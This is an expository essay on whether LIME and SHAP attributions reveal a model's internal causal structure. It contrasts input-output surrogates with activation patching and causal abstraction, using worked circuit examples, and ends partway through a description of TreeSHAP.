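# Do LIME and SHAP Reveal a Model's Internal Causal Structure?

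## What LIME and SHAP compute, and what a model's causal structure is

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes one input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, and gives every part of it an attribution, a number for that part's share in the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Both methods are widely used. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited the LIME paper by January 2025.

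Ribeiro and his co-authors illustrate LIME with a model that diagnoses flu. For one patient, LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor could easily read this list as an account of how the model reached its diagnosis. Whether it is one depends on what the weights LIME assigns to symptoms measure, and on what an account of a model's inner workings must include.

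### The model as something to query

Both methods start from the model function, the mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs, regardless of the steps the model uses to compute it. LIME only needs to query this function by feeding in different inputs and recording the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues call it "model-agnostic" for this reason, and they ran the same procedure on random forests, support vector machines and a neural network for images. Most versions of SHAP also need only queries, though some, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees, use the model's structure as well.

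### LIME

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text and superpixels, or contiguous patches of similar pixels, in a photograph. A row of ones and zeros records which parts are present, so the input being explained is represented by all ones. The classifier may work with different quantities. For example, a text classifier may turn every word into a long vector of numbers, but LIME still reports on words.

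LIME next makes several thousand altered copies of the input by switching parts off at random. Switching off a word deletes it from the text, and switching off a superpixel turns it grey. There is no equally obvious way to switch off a column in a table. Knab and colleagues describe two usual substitutes, a value drawn from a suitable distribution and a fixed reference value. LIME runs the model on every copy, records the outputs, and gives less weight to copies further from the original. It then uses the lasso (a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) to pick a small number $K$ of parts, and fits a linear model in those parts to the outputs. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

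Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $g$ is a candidate for the local surrogate, the simple model that imitates $f$ near the input $x$, and $G$ is the family of candidates, which in the LIME paper are linear models. For each altered copy $z$, with its row of ones and zeros $z'$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's. The proximity weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance, makes differences near $x$ count more than those far away. The width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood that counts as local. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short enough to read, because it is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than $K$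 parts and zero for the rest.

The paper acknowledges some limits of this design. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no choice of superpixels can express that, since the tint covers all of them. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear surrogate will fit it well. Users can estimate how well the surrogate fits from its remaining error on the altered copies.

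### SHAP

SHAP computes its scores using cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Dividing it requires a value function $v(S)$, which defines the model's prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. Few models accept missing inputs, so the unknown ones must be filled in. Interventional SHAP fills them in from their overall distribution, ignoring the known inputs, while conditional SHAP uses their distribution given the known inputs. The two methods are equivalent if the inputs are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then proposed assuming independence to simplify the calculation.

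With a value function in hand, the score of input $i$ among $d$ inputs is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The bracket is the change in the prediction when input $i$ joins the inputs already in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the inputs arrive in random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP score is therefore the average change that an input brings on arrival, taken over every possible order.

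Lundberg and Lee require that the scores and the average prediction $\phi_0$ sum to the model's output, so that $\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)$. They call this property local accuracy. If a flu model gives an average probability of 0.10 and gives this patient 0.70, the patient's scores must sum to 0.60. Lundberg and Lee also require that a missing input scores zero, and that an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that this uniqueness holds only for a given value function, and the theorem does not specify which one to use.

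For a linear model $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$ with independent inputs, the score of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, its weight times its distance from the average. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite proofs that both LIME and SHAP recover the coefficients of a linear function, but add that such guarantees cover the models that least need explaining.

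When inputs interact, the amount each one adds can depend on the order in which they arrive. Sarpong and Commey's running example is the product $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. If zero stands in for a missing input, the payoff is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever input arrives first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each input's average over the two orders is ½. If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead, $x_1$ already has its value, so its arrival changes nothing. The scores become 0 and 1, although the model and the prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey consider neither result an error, since each baseline represents a different comparison.

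### Kernel SHAP, and the sense in which SHAP is a surrogate

The Shapley formula calls for the value of every subset of inputs, which for 20 inputs means about a million. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version in the 2017 paper, reaches the same scores by regression. Lundberg and Lee keep LIME's objective, drop the penalty, and replace the proximity weight with

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

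where $M$ is the number of parts and $|z'|$ the number switched on. They prove that the best-fitting linear model under this weight has the Shapley values as its coefficients. The intuition they give is that the Shapley formula is a difference of averages, and an average is also what least squares returns as the best single guess for a set of numbers. The weight is infinite when all parts are on and when all are off. In practice this means that the fitted line must pass exactly through the actual prediction and through the average one, which is how local accuracy enters the regression.

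For the product example, the constraints give $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$. The model outputs 0 in the two remaining cases, where only one input is on, so the errors to minimise are $\phi_1^2$ and $\phi_2^2$ with equal weight, and the minimum is at ½ and ½. LIME's exponential weight gives a different answer. If each of the four on/off patterns enters the fit once, with an intercept and no penalty, both coefficients are $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. For $\sigma=1$ that is 0.73 each, and the surrogate predicts 0.93 at a point where the model's output is 1. The coefficients move towards 1 as the kernel narrows and towards ½ as it widens. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, reported more generally that the choice of kernel considerably affects how a non-linear effect is shared out.

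SHAP scores are thus also the coefficients of a surrogate, a linear model in on/off variables fitted to the value function. The two methods weight the fit differently. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, while the Shapley weight is symmetric. With four parts, copies that keep one or three parts each have weight ¼, and copies that keep two have weight ⅛. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes the regression as approximating a game by an additive one, in which every player contributes a fixed amount regardless of who else is present. This additive form comes from the method, so both LIME and SHAP describe the product model as a sum even though it contains no addition.

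### Causal models, interventions and patching

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that gives its value from the values of the others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its mechanism with a constant. The other mechanisms stay the same, and downstream variables are computed from the new value.

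In a chain of three variables, $X\to Z\to Y$, with $Z=X+1$ and $Y=3Z$, raising $X$ from 1 to 4 moves $Z$ from 2 to 5 and $Y$ from 6 to 15. With $X$ at 1, setting $Z$ to 10 makes $Y$ equal to 30 but doesn't change $X$, which is upstream. We can also test how much of $X$'s effect on $Y$ passes through $Z$ by reusing a value of $Z$ from another run. Running the chain with $X=4$ gives $Z=5$. If we then run it with $X=1$ but overwrite $Z$ with the saved 5, $Y$ is 15, the same as when $X=4$, so the whole effect passes through $Z$.

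If we add a direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$, so that $Y=3Z+X$, raising $X$ from 1 to 4 raises $Y$ from 7 to 19, a total effect of 12. Overwriting $Z$ as before, with $X$ left at 1, raises $Y$ only to 16. So 9 of the 12 comes through $Z$ and 3 comes directly from $X$. Someone who could only set $X$ and read $Y$ would measure the total correctly but couldn't separate the direct effect from the effect through $Z$.

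A neural network is a causal model of this sort with a very large number of variables, which are its units, and mechanisms fixed by its weights. Geiger and colleagues point out that its causal structure is in one sense already known, because the network's owner can look up every weight. But knowing millions of weights is not the same as understanding the network. Researchers therefore look for a much smaller causal model that matches the network under interventions on its internal units as well as its inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this relation causal abstraction. In one of their examples, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes a truth value for whether each pair matches, then compares the two values. They built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm and matched one group of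 units to each truth value. They then checked by program that swapping those units' values between runs always had the same effect as swapping the corresponding truth values in the algorithm. With checks of this kind, "internal causal structure" can be defined as the intermediate quantities that a model computes and how each depends on the others, as shown by interventions on them.

Borrowing values between runs is called activation patching when the values are a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Geiger and colleagues treat the term as a synonym for "interchange intervention". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a recipe for language models. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the model on the first and saves its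 activations. The researcher next runs the model on the second prompt, overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", repeating this for the other components. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching a component that deals only with those shared features will not move the output, but patching one that handles the landmark's identity should.

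Internal interventions such as patching supply the right kind of evidence about a model's causal structure, but a single patch supplies rather little of it. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, treats a change in the output as a sign that the patched activation was sufficient for the behaviour in that context, and an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere. The second inference can fail. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that fires only if A and B both do. In a run where A and B are both corrupted, restoring A alone leaves the output wrong, even though A is part of the circuit. Corrupting A in a clean run does reveal its role. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A reveals its role but corrupting it does not. Real language models contain this second arrangement, with backup components that take over when others fail.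 Heimersheim and Nanda also caution that a patching result applies only to the kinds of prompt used to obtain it.

### Three questions

The flu model can now serve to separate three questions that the word "why" tends to run together.

- What does an input do to the output? Change "headache" from yes to no in the record, leave the other entries alone, and compare the two predictions. The difference is the input effect.
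- By what internal steps does the model get from input to output? It might first compute something like "respiratory infection" and combine that with the patient's age, or it might add up the symptoms one by one. Finding out requires interventions on the intermediate quantities.
- What causes what in the world? Flu causes headaches. A painkiller may remove the headache, and with it part of the model's confidence, and the patient still has flu.

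Geiger and colleagues observe that feeding a model an altered input is itself an intervention, so LIME's queries do yield causal evidence. But LIME intervenes only on the input. Geiger and colleagues represent a model's behaviour as a causal model with two variables, input and output, and show that this is all LIME's measure of fit requires, however much internal structure the model or the surrogate has. According to Knab and colleagues, SHAP is similar to LIME in that both examine how outputs relate to inputs, without examining the model's internal workings.

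Even for the question about inputs, an attribution summarizes many queries, so it can differ from the effect of any one change. In the product example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, but SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of ½ and LIME, with $\sigma=1$, gives it 0.73.

A summary of this kind can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who mentioned snow as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. The students had learned about an input effect, which was enough to expose the model's flaw.

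The 2016 LIME paper calls its explanations "faithful" in the sense of local fidelity, which means that an explanation must correspond to how the model behaves near the input. A surrogate can meet this standard using the model's outputs alone. The paper notes that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a full description of the model. In later interpretability work, including that of Geiger and colleagues, "faithful" usually refers to how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning process behind the behaviour, which is a claim about internal steps.

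The paper's test of faithfulness comes somewhat closer to examining the inside of a model. The paper trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting them to at most 10 words per prediction, so it was known exactly which words each model had used. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 percent of those words, which is good evidence that LIME finds the inputs a simple model relies on. However, the score measures recall, so it does not count words that LIME listed but the model had not used. A decision tree also chooses which word to check next based on the result of the previous check, and a list could contain every word without showing that order.

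## Two circuits with the same outputs: why a surrogate cannot show the mechanism

Knowing which inputs a model uses is different from knowing how it combines them, even in models small enough to work through by hand, where every internal step is in plain view. Take two arithmetic circuits with three inputs each. Circuit A computes two intermediate values, $p=x_1x_2$ and $q=x_1x_3$, and adds them. Circuit B computes one intermediate value, $s=x_2+x_3$, and multiplies it by $x_1$:

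$$\text{A:}\quad y=p+q=x_1x_2+x_1x_3\qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad y=x_1s=x_1(x_2+x_3).$$

These are the two sides of the distributive law, so the circuits give the same output for every input, including fractions and negative numbers. But Circuit A uses $x_1$ twice, at the start, so both of its intermediate values depend on $x_1$, while Circuit B uses it once, at the end, so the intermediate value $s$ doesn't.

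### The same scores, but different patches

At the input $(1,1,1)$ both circuits output 2. If zero stands in for a missing input, the baseline $(0,0,0)$ gives 0, so SHAP divides 2 among the three inputs. Adding $x_2$ raises the output by 1 if $x_1$ is already present and by nothing otherwise. In a random order $x_1$ comes before $x_2$ half the time, so $x_2$ scores ½, and $x_3$ scores ½ for the same reason. Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 1 for each of the other two inputs already present, which averages 1. The scores are therefore $(1, ½, ½)$. The calculation uses only the circuits' outputs, so the scores are the same for A and B.

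A linear surrogate gives the same slopes. There are eight ways to switch three inputs on or off. Both circuits output 2 at $(1,1,1)$, 1 at $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, and 0 at the other five. A least-squares fit with equal weight on all eight is

$$g(x)=-\tfrac12+x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3 .$$

This surrogate is exact at four of the eight inputs and off by ½ at the rest. For example, it predicts 1.5 at $(1,1,1)$, and it predicts ½ at $(0,1,1)$, where both circuits output 0. LIME's exponential weight, set as in the earlier product example with $\sigma=1$, raises the slopes to about 1.46, 0.73 and 0.73 for both circuits.

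Activation patching does separate the two circuits. We first run each circuit on $(0,1,1)$ and save the intermediate values. In A, $p$ and $q$ are both 0 because $x_1$ is 0. In B, $s$ is 2. We then run each circuit on $(1,1,1)$ and replace one intermediate value with its saved value. In A, replacing $p$ changes it to 0 while $q$ stays at 1, so the output falls from 2 to 1. In B, $s$ is 2 in both runs, so replacing it leaves the output at 2. The results differ because $p$ depends on $x_1$ and $s$ does not.

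The result depends on which run supplies the saved value. In this table, the main run always uses the input $(1,1,1)$, which gives an output of 2 without patching.

| Saved value comes from the run on | Output of A after patching $p$ | Output of B after patching $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,1,1)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $(1,0,1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who tried only the middle row would see no difference between the circuits. Patching can reveal the mechanism only if the researcher chooses runs for which the candidate mechanisms would produce different results.

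The difference matters when someone edits the circuit itself. Fixing $p$ at 0 turns A into $x_1x_3$, which still responds to two of its inputs, while fixing $s$ at 0 makes B output 0 for every input. The scores are the same for both circuits, so nobody could predict these results from them.

### The argument in steps

The circuits illustrate a general argument, which has four steps.

1. A version of LIME or SHAP that only queries the model works from the model's outputs. Its scores depend on the model function, the input to be explained, and settings such as the baseline and the kernel.
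2. Two models with different internal causal structures can have the same model function, as A and B do.
3. With the same input and settings, such an explainer gives both models the same scores.
4. Nobody can therefore work out from the scores alone which of the two structures produced them.

Any rule that infers a mechanism from the scores must return the same answer for $(1, ½, ½)$ whether they came from A or from B, so it is wrong about at least one of them. A better kernel, more samples or a more flexible surrogate would not help, because each only changes how the explainer summarises the model function. Even the complete function would not distinguish A from B, because both circuits compute it. LIME's coefficients may differ slightly between runs because it chooses its altered copies at random, but this variation contains no information about the circuit.

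Scores can still rule out some mechanisms. With this baseline, a circuit that never reads $x_3$ would give $x_3$ a SHAP score of 0, so a score of ½ rules out such a circuit. Outside knowledge of the circuit's construction can rule out others. An engineer who knew that the circuit multiplies only once could exclude A and infer from the formula that the circuit works like B.

The argument also holds only if the explainer has access to nothing but outputs. It doesn't cover TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of a decision tree, or Shapley values computed for internal units such as $p$ and $s$, which require interventions inside the model. The second step applies beyond hand-built circuits, because trained networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task.

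Scores also lose some information about the function the model computes. A third circuit that computes $x_1+½x_2+½x_3$ has the same SHAP scores, $(1, ½, ½)$, at $(1,1,1)$ with the zero baseline, and an unweighted linear fit has the same slopes. Yet this circuit contains no interaction between inputs, and at $(0,1,1)$ it outputs 1 where A and B output 0. Querying that input is enough to distinguish it from A and B, but no query can distinguish A from B.

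### Implementation invariance as a virtue

Some designers of attribution methods require this property. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires that such networks always receive identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to how the network is built. They also give a practical reason: a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training may reach either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, perhaps only because of a different random start. They consider it undesirable for the attributions to depend on which set training reaches.

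Their own example uses two small networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The first network subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and the second subtracts it before. Whenever the inner sums differ, both are zero or negative, so the outer ReLU outputs 0 for both. At $(3,1)$ both networks output 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 for both networks.

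DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit back from the output through each layer, gives different answers for the two networks. It compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline. In the first network, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −1 to the inner sum, which rises from −1 to 1. The outer ReLU turns this rise of 2 into a rise of 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the contributions are 2 and −1, the inner sum rises from 0 to 1, and the outer ReLU leaves that rise unchanged, so the scores are 2 and −1. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider this a defect in both DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method. They say LIME satisfies the axiom, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as satisfying it too. According to that paper, attributions that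 break the axiom may carry information about a model's architecture.

A method can also satisfy the axiom while using the network's internals. Sundararajan and his colleagues propose integrated gradients, which averages the output's rate of change with respect to each input along a straight line from the baseline, then multiplies by how far that input has moved. Software computes these rates by working backwards through the network. For circuit A it adds the effect of $x_1$ through $p$ to its effect through $q$, and for circuit B it reads off $s$. Both calculations give $x_2+x_3$, as the chain rule guarantees, so integrated gradients gives both circuits $(1, ½, ½)$ once more. The invariance argument applies to any method whose scores depend only on the model function, even if the method uses the weights to compute them.

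The axiom makes sense for someone who wants to know which inputs produced the output of 2. Every input change affects A and B equally, so that person has no reason to want different answers for them. Sundararajan and colleagues say they aim to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and they acknowledge at the end of the paper that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. Violating the axiom wouldn't be enough to recover that logic either. DeepLIFT's scores of 2 and −1 show that it treats the two networks differently, but a reader with only those two numbers could not work out where the second network subtracts 1.

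### Fidelity as agreement between two-variable causal models

The theory of causal abstraction makes the limitation more exact. Geiger and colleagues define a general measure of how well one causal model approximates another. A user of the measure has to choose three things, namely a way to score how closely the two models' states match, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the scores. They then show which choices turn it into LIME's measure of fidelity. The user compares only outputs, intervenes only by setting the input to some $z$ in a neighbourhood $\Delta_x$ of the explained input $x$, with every $z$ equally likely, and takes the average:

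$$\frac{1}{|\Delta_x|}\sum_{z\in\Delta_x}\mathrm{Distance}\bigl(f(z),\,g(z)\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model and $g$ is the surrogate. LIME's loss compares their outputs on perturbed copies of the input, squaring the differences and giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

The formula contains only outputs, so two-variable causal models are enough to describe it. In the paper's words, the surrogate "lacks any connection to the internal causal dynamics" of the model it explains, even when it is a decision tree whose branches a reader might interpret as causal steps.

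Geiger and colleagues turn the same general measure into a test of mechanism by adding interventions on intermediate values. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions, or patches, after which the model and the hypothesis about it give the same output. If every patched value comes from a run on the same input, the patches change nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs, which is all that a surrogate's fidelity can establish.

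The measures give different results for the two circuits. Suppose the black box is circuit A, and a researcher hypothesizes that it works like circuit B, with the pair $(p,q)$ corresponding to $s$. The hypothesis predicts the correct output for all eight on/off inputs. To test it by patching, the researcher replaces $p$ and $q$ in the main run with their values from a second run. Pairing each of the eight inputs for the main run with each of the eight for the second gives 64 cases. If the hypothesis were right, the patched output would be $x_1$ from the main run times $x_2+x_3$ from the second. But patching both $p$ and $q$ in circuit A carries over the second run's entire output, including the effect of its $x_1$. The predicted and actual outputs agree in only 40 of the 64 cases, or 62.5 percent.

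The disagreements occur when the two runs differ in $x_1$ and the supplying run has $x_2$ or $x_3$ switched on. Whenever $x_1$ is 0, circuit A's $p$ and $q$ are both 0 regardless of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the pair does not record their sum. Under Geiger and colleagues' definitions, this is enough to reject the hypothesized match, because the single state $(0,0)$ would have to stand for $s=0$, $s=1$ and $s=2$.

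There are also many more internal tests than input-output tests. The hand-built network that compares pairs of shapes has only 81 possible inputs, so 81 runs cover every case. A test of the proposed algorithm inside the network combines a main run with one or two other runs that supply internal values. There are 6,561 such combinations with one other run and 531,441 with two. Passing all these tests is much harder than matching 81 outputs, and the extra tests check the algorithm itself.

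### Whether anyone promised a mechanism

One could reply that this doesn't count against LIME or SHAP, because their designers never claimed to show a mechanism. The original papers largely support this reply. Ribeiro and colleagues defined faithfulness by the model's behaviour near the input, as the previous section described. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) tabulates definitions of "explanation" from the literature on explainable AI, including one from Lundberg and Lee, an "interpretable approximation" of the original model. Other definitions in the table are more demanding. One defines an explanation as information about an event's causal history, and another as the assignment of causal responsibility. A reader who understands "explanation" in one of these causal senses will expect more from a SHAP chart than it contains.

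The reply concedes the main point, that the scores do not show internal steps, and recent work on mechanisms starts from the same premise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe LIME and SHAP as explaining decisions by input-output sensitivity or feature importance, not by the internal mechanisms that compute an answer. But Sullivan (2024) observes in *SIDEs* that current work often describes the ultimate goal of such methods as uncovering how black-box models make decisions. That phrase could refer to what the inputs do or to how the model combines them, and the invariance argument applies only to the second meaning.

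Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends explainable AI on a different ground. He argues that it can supply public reasons for an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty about what caused an output should not disqualify it, because induction always carries a risk of error, even in science done entirely by people. This is persuasive for input effects, where more queries usually reduce the uncertainty. But even a complete record of outputs could not distinguish circuit A from circuit B, because their outputs are identical. Distinguishing them requires internal evidence, which a single patch with values from $(0,1,1)$ would provide.

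### Whether an idealised account can still explain

A more ambitious reply is that an explanation may misdescribe how a model works and still give real understanding of it. Fleisher (2022) defends this view in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* against what he calls the rationalization objection. Its proponents point out that a LIME surrogate computes a very different algorithm from the black box and sometimes makes different predictions. They conclude that it offers only a rationalisation, like an excuse made up afterwards. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models, which deliberately misrepresent their subjects, so understanding a model requires neither perfect fidelity nor a similar algorithm. A shorter statement of the view, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, describes how LIME's linear surrogate drops causally unimportant features and highlights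 the causal patterns that matter for the output, which makes it simple enough for people without technical training to understand.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on which distortions are harmless. Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's criterion that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the phenomenon. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that particles do not interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms, which become negligible under those conditions. At high pressure the corrections matter, and physicists switch to another law.

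Sullivan contrasts this with the Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. The simplification shifted blame from highways to farms, and the institute later removed it. Both the good and the bad idealisation contain falsehoods, but the nitrogen model's was bad because it affected the answer people wanted from the model.

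The result of applying Strevens's criterion to circuits A and B depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain how the output responds to the inputs, it makes no difference whether a circuit computes $p$ and $q$ or computes $s$ instead, because swapping the circuits never changes an output. Leaving out the intermediate values is then as legitimate as ignoring collisions in a thin gas. Fleisher is right that such an explanation doesn't need to follow the model's algorithm.

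The surrogate's linear form is a separate distortion, and it can be harmful even for this purpose. In both circuits, $x_2$ has an effect of 1 when $x_1$ is on and no effect when $x_1$ is off, but the unweighted surrogate gives it an effect of ½ in either case. A user who wants to know what $x_2$ does when $x_1$ is off therefore gets a wrong answer about something that makes a difference to the output. If $x_1$ stays at 1, both circuits reduce to $x_2+x_3$, and a linear surrogate fitted to those inputs alone would be exact. Like the gas law, the surrogate is reliable only under certain conditions, and its user has to know what they are. Sullivan concludes from a qualitative analysis that leading feature-importance methods are prone to this sort of failure in practice, although she thinks the failures can be reduced.

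If the phenomenon is how the model computes its output, the intermediate values are the details that make the difference. An idealised account could still leave out a great deal, but it would have to include something true of circuit A and false of circuit B, and LIME produces the same account for both. The two-step algorithm for comparing shapes does idealise a mechanism, since it leaves out many of the network's units and reduces groups of numbers to "true" or "false". That simplification is justified because Geiger and colleagues checked it by swapping values inside the network. A surrogate fitted to outputs has passed no such check, so the comparison with physics supports using it as an account of behaviour but gives no reason to trust it as an account of the steps.

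### Rudin's objection and the case from medicine

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, because explanations added afterwards must be wrong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her reasoning that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, and argues that they are about as accurate for many tasks. Fleisher agrees that comparable accuracy, where it holds, is a strong reason to prefer such models, but notes that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for deep networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation.

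Hatherley and his co-authors accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that doctors benefit from them anyway. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment either, yet we still rely on those experts. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps of the influential regions than with the black-box system alone, and were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. They also cite a study by Wang and Yin, which found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changed inputs. They argue that a doctor who can make such predictions has some degree of causal understanding of the system.

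This evidence is mixed. The X-ray experiment tested heatmaps, not LIME or SHAP, and Hatherley and colleagues report other studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine or made the team of person and AI perform worse. More importantly, people can benefit from explanations in this way without knowing anything about the model's internal steps. A doctor who could predict the effect of every input change on circuit A would make the same correct predictions about circuit B. The causal understanding that Hatherley and colleagues have in mind is knowledge of input effects, which they aptly call "functional understanding".

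Rudin's argument also needs a qualification, because "what the original model computes" can mean the function or the steps. Circuit B computes the same function as circuit A but would be a false description of A's steps, so a surrogate can match every output and still misdescribe the mechanism. An incomplete explanation, however, isn't necessarily wrong. In both circuits, $x_1$ has a SHAP score of 1 at $(1,1,1)$, relative to a baseline of zero. It would be an error to read that score as a description of the steps, or as the effect of changing $x_1$ alone, which is 2.

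Her warning is stronger against surrogates that get the model's behaviour wrong. Sullivan cites tests in which the best feature-importance method only approached 85 percent agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. She also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who kept both LIME and SHAP from detecting the most important feature in a classification. A bank or hospital that relied on such an explanation would be mistaken about what the inputs do, whatever its view of mechanisms.

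One might still ask why the mechanism should matter for decisions at all, if two models that agree on every input would treat every patient alike. For A and B, it matters only to someone who plans to edit the circuit. But we know that A and B agree everywhere because algebra proves it, and nobody has such a proof for two large networks. In practice, people know that a model behaves well on the inputs they have tried. Suppose that a circuit computes

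$$y=x_1x_2+x_1x_3+8x_1(1-x_1).$$

The last term is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1. SHAP with a zero baseline uses only such inputs to explain $(1,1,1)$, so the scores are still $(1, ½, ½)$. The unweighted fit to the eight on/off inputs is also unchanged. But at $(½,1,1)$, circuits A and B output 1, while this circuit outputs 3. Queries at fractional values of $x_1$ would reveal the difference, but anyone who could read the formula would see the extra term without making any queries.

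## Two decision trees with the same outputs: a version of SHAP that reads the model's structure

The argument from the two circuits applies to explainers whose scores depend on the model only through its outputs. It doesn't cover path-dependent TreeSHAP, one of the most common ways of explaining decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests on single inputs, and path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different scores when the order of the tests changes, even if every output stays the same. It should therefore be a good candidate for a version of SHAP that reveals how a model works inside.

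### How the algorithm fills in unknown inputs

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced TreeSHAP in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* to make SHAP fast enough for models with thousands of trees. They wanted to compute conditional SHAP values, which require the model's average output given each possible set of known inputs. Those averages are hard to estimate from data, so the algorithm estimates them from the tree, using the recorded number of training examples that passed through each node.

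To find the value of a set $S$ of known inputs, the algorithm starts at the root. When a node tests a known input, the algorithm follows the branch that the explained example would take. When a node tests an unknown input, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's training examples. For a node $j$ with children $a$ and $b$, and $n_j$ training examples at the node, the rule is

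$$G(j)=\begin{cases}\text{the leaf's value} & \text{if } j \text{ is a leaf,}\\[2pt] G(\text{the child that } x \text{ goes to}) & \text{if } j \text{ tests an input in } S,\\[2pt] \dfrac{n_a}{n_j}\,G(a)+\dfrac{n_b}{n_j}\,G(b) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

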